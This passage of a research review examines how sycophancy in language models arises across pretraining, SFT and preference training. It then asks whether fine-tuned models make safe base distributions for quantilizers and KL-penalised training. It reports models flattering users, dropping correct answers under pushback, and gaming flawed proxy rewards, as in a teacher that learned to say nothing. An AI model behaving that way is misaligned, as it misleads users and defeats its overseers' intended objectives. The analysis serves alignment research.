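*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided the main evidence for blaming sycophancy on preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) summarises the finding: people, and models trained to predict their preferences, often favoured well-written sycophantic answers. Training a model to produce answers they prefer should therefore make it more sycophantic.

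In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made the model obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other reward signals that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials liked it. The incident shows that rewarding approval can make a model more sycophantic, but not how sycophantic GPT-4o was after SFT.

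Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared SFT and DPO on the same answers. They used 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 ways. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. When the researchers continued SFT on only the preferred answers from the DPO data, the rate rose by less than half as much.

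The DPO data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user. In about half of it, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two models' answers, while SFT uses only the preferred ones. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in that half and trained on it alone, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

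The result shows that SFT can pass on some of a teacher's sycophancy through apparently neutral answers, but that DPO can pass on much more. It doesn't show how much sycophancy the original SFT added to OLMo 3, because Blank and colleagues didn't test the pretrained model.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on three open models at each training stage. In the pushback test, the user argues against a correct answer to a maths or medical question. The opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues. The social test scores advice on whether it comforts the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers.

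| Test | Model | Pretrained | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
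| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that every SFT model had at least 85% of the final model's score. This overstates SFT's role in the opinion test, where a neutral model would score 50%. OLMo 3 was 21.6 points above neutral after pretraining, 29.6 after SFT and 43.5 at the end, so the SFT model was only 68% as far above neutral as the final model. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning with automatic checks, not from preference training. For SmolLM3, most of the increase came from an extra training stage on reasoning data before SFT.

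The social scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the pretrained and SFT models. Models became much more likely to comfort the user and avoid direct guidance, but they already accepted most premises before SFT. So these results give little support to the idea that demonstrations teach a model to accept a user's premise.

In the pushback test, SFT seems to make models less sycophantic, but the comparison with pretrained models isn't fair. Pretrained models have no chat format, so the researchers gave them a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:" after the user's objection. Those words suggest that the answer should change.

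Yao and colleagues got the opposite result with multiple-choice questions and a plain objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models they measured mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often at the same level of confidence. Among the Tülu 3 checkpoints, the SFT model gave in most and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. But when the user's claim came before the question, pretrained models already deferred to it, and did so more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn during pretraining to defer to claims in a prompt, and learn during post-training to give in to objections.

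That distinction resolves some of the disagreement between Perez and colleagues and those who blame post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that pretrained models generally gave in to hints and similar cues much less than their tuned versions did. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also compares pretrained and tuned models. Neither study separates SFT from later training, so they can't settle the rest of the disagreement.

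SFT also isn't always the first time a model sees demonstrations. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 series of open models across 741 checkpoints. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then measured how much more often it dropped that verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction data to the last part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Comparing OLMo 3 before and after SFT would therefore miss much of the sycophancy that instruction data may have taught it.

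### Finding sycophancy in the training data

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a way to track traits such as sycophancy inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use it to monitor unwanted changes during fine-tuning, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

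Yang and colleagues used a similar vector to score training data. They computed it from 450 pairs of answers that differed only in whether the chosen letter agreed with the user, and confirmed that adding it to the model's activations made answers more sycophantic. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets.

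These scores are weak evidence of what causes sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the vector may partly measure a cheerful tone. Counting examples can also be misleading, because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the preferred answers scored higher in all three models. Yang and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the high-scoring data. Blank and colleagues filtered the DPO data with a similar method. Removing up to 60,000 examples had little effect on sycophancy, although the method worked for other behaviours.

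Stronger chat models that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT answers. Some of the sycophancy that a model learns in SFT could therefore come from an earlier model's preference training.

### Isolating the effect of SFT

None of these studies isolates how much sycophancy ordinary demonstrations add. To measure it, researchers would need a model pretrained without deliberately added instruction data, and answers written by people instead of chat models. They could then fine-tune several copies of the model on the same questions. In the data for one copy, users would state only true beliefs and the answers would confirm them. In the data for another, 20% of the beliefs would be false and the answers would correct the false ones. A third copy would be trained on the same questions and answers without any user beliefs. Repeating each version with warm and neutral wording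 would separate the effect of tone.

The tests would include plain questions, bare mentions of an option, false beliefs and objections, and would compare models at equal confidence. The pretrained model's prompt would need worked examples with both users who are right and users who are wrong. If agreement in the demonstrations teaches sycophancy, the copy trained only on true beliefs should defer more than the copy trained without beliefs. The copy trained on corrections should resist false beliefs about facts it has learned. On other facts, it should still agree about 80% of the time, because it can't distinguish the users who are wrong.

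## Whether a fine-tuned model satisfies a bound on every kind of harm

SFT appears to make some harms rarer and others more common, so a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be a safer base distribution for a quantilizer in every respect. It may still be the better choice, depending on how much each harm matters, how strongly the quantilizer has to select, and whether its proxy for usefulness gives harmful answers higher scores.

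### Adding up several harms

Suppose an answer $a$ can do $n$ kinds of harm. Let $c_i(a) \ge 0$ be the amount of harm $i$ it does, and let the weight $w_i \ge 0$ express how much that harm matters. The total cost is $c(a) = \sum_i w_i\,c_i(a)$. The cost bound holds for any cost that is never negative, so it applies to each harm separately and to the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c_i] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c_i].$$

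As an example with invented figures, suppose that SFT cuts toxic answers from 2% to 0.2% but raises confident falsehoods from 10% to 15%.

| Harm | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Ceilings at $q = 0.5$ | Ceilings at $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 2% | 0.2% | 4% and 0.4% | 20% and 2% |
| Confident falsehoods | 10% | 15% | 20% and 30% | 100% and 150% |
| Total, equal weights | 12% | 15.2% | 24% and 30.4% | 120% and 152% |

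If toxic answers and falsehoods are weighted equally, the fine-tuned model does more harm, because SFT lowers toxicity by 1.8 percentage points but raises falsehood by 5. It does less harm only if a toxic answer counts for more than about 2.8 times as much as a falsehood. At $q = 0.1$, the ceiling on falsehoods is at least 100% for both models, so it provides no guarantee. The ceiling on toxicity is still informative, and it is ten times lower for the fine-tuned model.

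A developer who doesn't know how much weight each harm deserves would want a fine-tuned model that is at least as good as the original under any weights. This requires that no harm increase, because a model that increases even one harm is worse when all the weight is on that harm. The requirement is also sufficient, since every term in the weighted sum of harms then stays the same or shrinks. It is demanding, but quantilizers are meant for situations where the weights are unknown. A developer who could measure and weigh every harm could subtract them from the proxy and would have much less need of a bound.

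No change to a model can satisfy the condition if it is taken literally. A cost function could assign a cost of 1 to a single answer and 0 to all the others. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to 1, a change that makes some answers less likely must make others more likely, and some cost function will penalise one of those. The comparison therefore has to be limited to answers that could plausibly do harm. SFT would then satisfy the condition if it made only harmless answers more likely, such as true statements and refusals.

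### When selection reaches the ceiling

The ceiling describes the worst case, and selection may do much less damage. Let $r(a) = Q(a)/\gamma(a)$ be the factor by which the quantilizer changes the probability of an answer. This factor lies between 0 and $1/q$ and averages 1 under the base distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma[r\,c] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c] + \mathrm{Cov}_\gamma(r, c).$$

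*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a covariance of this kind to analyse how reinforcement learning changes a model's true reward. For a quantilizer, the covariance means that harm rises when the proxy tends to rank harmful answers highly and falls when it tends to rank them low.

In the invented example, 15% of the fine-tuned model's answers are confident falsehoods. If the proxy's ranking is unrelated to truth, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ still gives false answers 15% of the time. If a third of the falsehoods, or 5% of all answers, rank in the top tenth, half the quantilizer's answers are false. If two-thirds of the falsehoods rank there, all its answers are false.

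A proxy that rewards detail could easily have this preference, and one trained on people's ratings may also favour agreement. The strength of the preference will differ between proxies, but a developer can measure it by ranking a large sample of answers and counting the falsehoods in the top tenth.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why errors on common outputs are especially hard to contain. Its example has five possible outputs, which allows exact calculation, and the base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates poor outputs that are initially rare. Optimising it moderately raises the true reward to about 0.67, but optimising it harder lowers the reward to 0.40. Another proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. The same happens with best-of-$N$ selection,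 which draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-$N$ has a cap much like a quantilizer's, since no answer can become more than $N$ times as likely.

Quantilizers work best against rare harms. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose this plan if the base distribution gives it very little probability. Quantilizing doesn't offer the same protection against confidently stating a false birthday, because such answers are ordinary for a model that has learned to guess.

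Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, reach a similar conclusion by counting options. They study an agent that sees the wrong reward in up to $m$ "corrupt" states. Their quantilizer picks at random from the set $S_\delta$ of states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. Its average loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most

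$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{|S_\delta|}\right).$$

If at least as many states could be corrupt as there are states in $S_\delta$, the bound guarantees nothing.

They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile and up to four good tiles. The corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave none, and each good tile gave 0.9. With $\delta = 0.8$, the quantilizer's average true reward was 0.05 with one good tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four, although individual runs varied widely. A conventional reinforcement learning agent never averaged more than about 0.03.

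Everitt and colleagues sample evenly from states, but a language model's answers have unequal probabilities, so the relevant quantity for a language model is the share of its top fraction of answers that is false. They also warn that choosing randomly among policies does not help if all the high-scoring policies get their reward from the same corrupt state. A language model can have the same problem if its highest-scoring answers are different wordings of one false claim.

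A developer could try to remove the falsehoods before selecting. Suppose an automatic checker rejects 80% of the fine-tuned model's false answers and accepts everything else. Falsehoods then make up 3 of the remaining 88 percentage points, or 3.4%, and the ceiling at $q = 0.1$ falls from 150% to 34%. But the falsehoods that pass the checker may be the most plausible ones, and a proxy for usefulness may rank those highly too. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term safety hacking for a selected output that passes a learned safety check but breaks the real safety rule.

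### Reasons to prefer the fine-tuned model anyway

A defender of SFT can correctly object that the cost bound requires only that the base distribution's harm be low, not that it be lower than the pretrained model's. If a developer can tolerate toxic text in 5% of answers and falsehoods in 1%, then at $q = 0.1$ the base distribution may produce toxic text in at most 0.5% of answers and falsehoods in at most 0.1%. The invented fine-tuned model meets the toxicity limit, which the pretrained model does not, but its rate of falsehoods is 150 times the limit.

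Real models can be even further from such a standard when they answer factual questions from memory, as Becker and colleagues' biography test showed. A model that refuses more often, or answers from a supplied text, would have a better chance of meeting it.

It is also hard to show that a rare harm is rare enough. A developer who checks $n$ independent answers and finds no harmful ones can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The developer cannot count harms that nobody has thought of, and so needs another reason to trust the base distribution for those.

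Another argument for the fine-tuned model is that many small errors may matter less than a few disasters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an ordinary falsehood counts as 1 unit of harm and a grave harm, such as usable instructions for a serious crime, counts as 10,000. Suppose also that SFT reduces grave harms from one in 10,000 answers to one in 100,000 but raises falsehoods from 10% to 15% of answers. The expected harm per answer falls from 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 units to 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the fine-tuned model is much safer despite its extra falsehoods.

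This assumes that falsehoods never cause grave harm. A wrong drug dose, stated confidently to someone who doesn't check it, could do as much damage as the criminal instructions. If a fraction $s$ of falsehoods each add 10,000 units of harm, the 5 extra percentage points of falsehoods add $0.05 \times 10{,}000 \times s = 500s$ to the fine-tuned model's relative harm. That cancels its advantage of 0.85 when $s$ is about 0.0017, or one falsehood in 590. A developer should therefore sort falsehoods by their likely consequences instead of treating them all as minor, and do the same for cases where the model agrees with a user's dangerous belief.

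The third argument, and probably the strongest, is that a more useful model needs less selection. Suppose the quantilizer gives acceptable answers with $q = 0.1$ when it samples from the fine-tuned model but needs $q = 0.02$ with the pretrained model. The bound on a harm is then 10 times its rate in the fine-tuned model, or 50 times its rate in the pretrained model. SFT could make a harm almost five times as common and the fine-tuned model would still have the lower bound. For example, if SFT tripled a serious harm from one in 100,000 answers to three, the bound would be 0.03% for the fine-tuned model and 0.05% for the pretrained one.

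This changes the comparison for rare harms, but the bound on common ones is still too loose to be useful. In the first invented example, the ceilings on falsehoods would be 150% for the fine-tuned model and 500% for the pretrained model, so neither would rule out any rate of falsehoods. The fine-tuned model's advantage also depends on how the developer prompts the pretrained model. A few worked examples in the prompt can make a pretrained model answer questions reliably, as *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found with Mistral 7B. If both models then give acceptable answers at $q = 0.1$, the fine-tuned model loses its fivefold allowance, and any harm that SFT has increased has a higher ceiling in the fine-tuned model than in the pretrained one.

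### Where the trust in a base distribution comes from

Carey makes explicit what a quantilizer needs from its demonstrations. He divides an action's true value into the proxy score $U$ and an implicit reward $I$, which covers everything the proxy leaves out. Demonstrations are "$k$-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least $-k$. If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some $b \ge 0$, a quantilizer's true performance satisfies

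$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

When $b = 0$, the proxy misses only harms, and the possible loss is the familiar $k/q$.

For a language model, $k$ has to describe the model rather than its demonstrators. Suppose each falsehood costs 1 point, and the demonstrators state falsehoods in 0.5% of their answers but the fine-tuned model does so in 15%. At $q = 0.1$, the possible loss is 0.05 points if the quantilizer samples from the demonstrators and 1.5 points if it samples from the model. When $b$ is above zero, SFT could also lower $k$ by making a model's answers better on average, while making its worst answers more common.

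Carey's experiments suggest that the guarantee is a poor predictor of which method works best. In all three of his tasks, quantilizers got a higher true score than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. One of those agents had to move a simulated hopping robot forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so it leaned and fell over. Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, although pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples of the demonstrators' behaviour and could only approximate the distribution the theory requires.

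People who suggest building a quantilizer from a language model often assume that the base distribution is safe. In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposes training a language model or human imitator "that you think is safe" and sampling from its best answers. Another suggests using a pretrained model that has had no reinforcement learning. The first proposal could include an instruction-tuned model, but the reader doesn't say how a developer would establish that the model is safe.

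The closest practical example is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from an instruction-tuned model, as in InstructGPT. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call ChatGPT the most prominent example of keeping a system close to an approximation of a "(somewhat) trusted policy".

### Penalising drift instead of capping it

Such training usually tries to maximise

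$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base distribution, $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution, $R$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

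*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior and the proxy reward as the evidence. If two falsehoods receive the same reward, the one with the higher prior probability therefore also ends up more likely.

In the first invented example, suppose the proxy gives confident falsehoods a reward of 1 and all other answers 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. Training then multiplies the odds of a falsehood by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Falsehoods rise from 10% to 45% of answers if training starts from the pretrained model, and from 15% to 57% if it starts from the fine-tuned one.

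The penalty can also let the probability of a rare harm rise far more than a quantilizer would. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its base distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 answer to at most 0.1%. A model with the same KL divergence could give that answer 32% of the time, if nearly all of the divergence came from making that answer more likely. If the proxy's scores are limited to a range of width $D$, the solution above can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^{D/\beta}$, but this is about 22,000 when $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1$.

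Another weakness is that the penalty discourages useful repairs as much as harmful changes. The model in the composer example outputs "I'm not sure" 2% of the time. Training it to do so every time would produce a KL divergence of 3.9, the same as training it to always output an insult that also started at 2%. Changing $\beta$ raises or lowers the penalty for both changes together. A better penalty would be small for corrections to the model's confidence and large for any other change, but it would need some way to distinguish the two.

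A quantilizer's cap also limits how much it can improve a model. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, says "I don't know" 2% of the time and otherwise picks one of 365 dates at random. It then refuses or gives the right date about 2.3% of the time. Even with a proxy that ranks those answers first, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can raise this at most tenfold, to 23%, so it must give a false date at least 77% of the time. If the base distribution refused 10% of the time, the same quantilizer could always refuse. Demonstrations without refusals can therefore leave a model that no proxy can make safe at $q = 0.1$.

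Cohen and colleagues also point out that a system can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a contractor never states a certain falsehood, but a model trained on the contractor's answers states it 1% of the time. SFT makes the divergence from the contractor to the model small, and here it is only 0.01. If reinforcement learning leaves the model unchanged, its penalty is zero. But the divergence from the model to the contractor is infinite, because the model sometimes states a falsehood that the contractor never states.

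They also prove that this gap can persist however much training data there is. Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and favours shorter ones. In a new kind of situation, the imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that the demonstrator would never choose. A system that maximises a flawed reward can then switch to one of these behaviours while adding only a small, fixed amount to the KL divergence. No real language model is such an imitator, so the theorem suggests a risk for real models rather than demonstrating a failure in them.

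To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers used the pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B as both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to elicit student replies with positive sentiment, and limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. GPT-3.5 preferred the trained teacher to the original in only 11% of comparisons, and in 15% when the limit was 10. The researchers didn't test an instruction-tuned model, which might have given less probability to silence but could still have had other bad habits that training would amplify.

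Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. In the composer example, one plausible contractor says "Vienna" 98% of the time, another "Prague" and a third "Budapest", and all three say "I'm not sure" the other 2% of the time. Every city gets a probability of zero from at least one of them, so the cautious imitator never names a city. It says "I'm not sure" 2% of the time and asks for help the other 98%.

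If the real demonstrator is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, except asking for help. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator. If asking for help is harmless, the same inequality would carry over to a quantilizer, whose harm would be at most $1/q$ times the contractors' own. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. Recall Rewrite takes a small step in the same direction by editing the training answers to remove claims the model doesn't know, but it comes with no guarantee.
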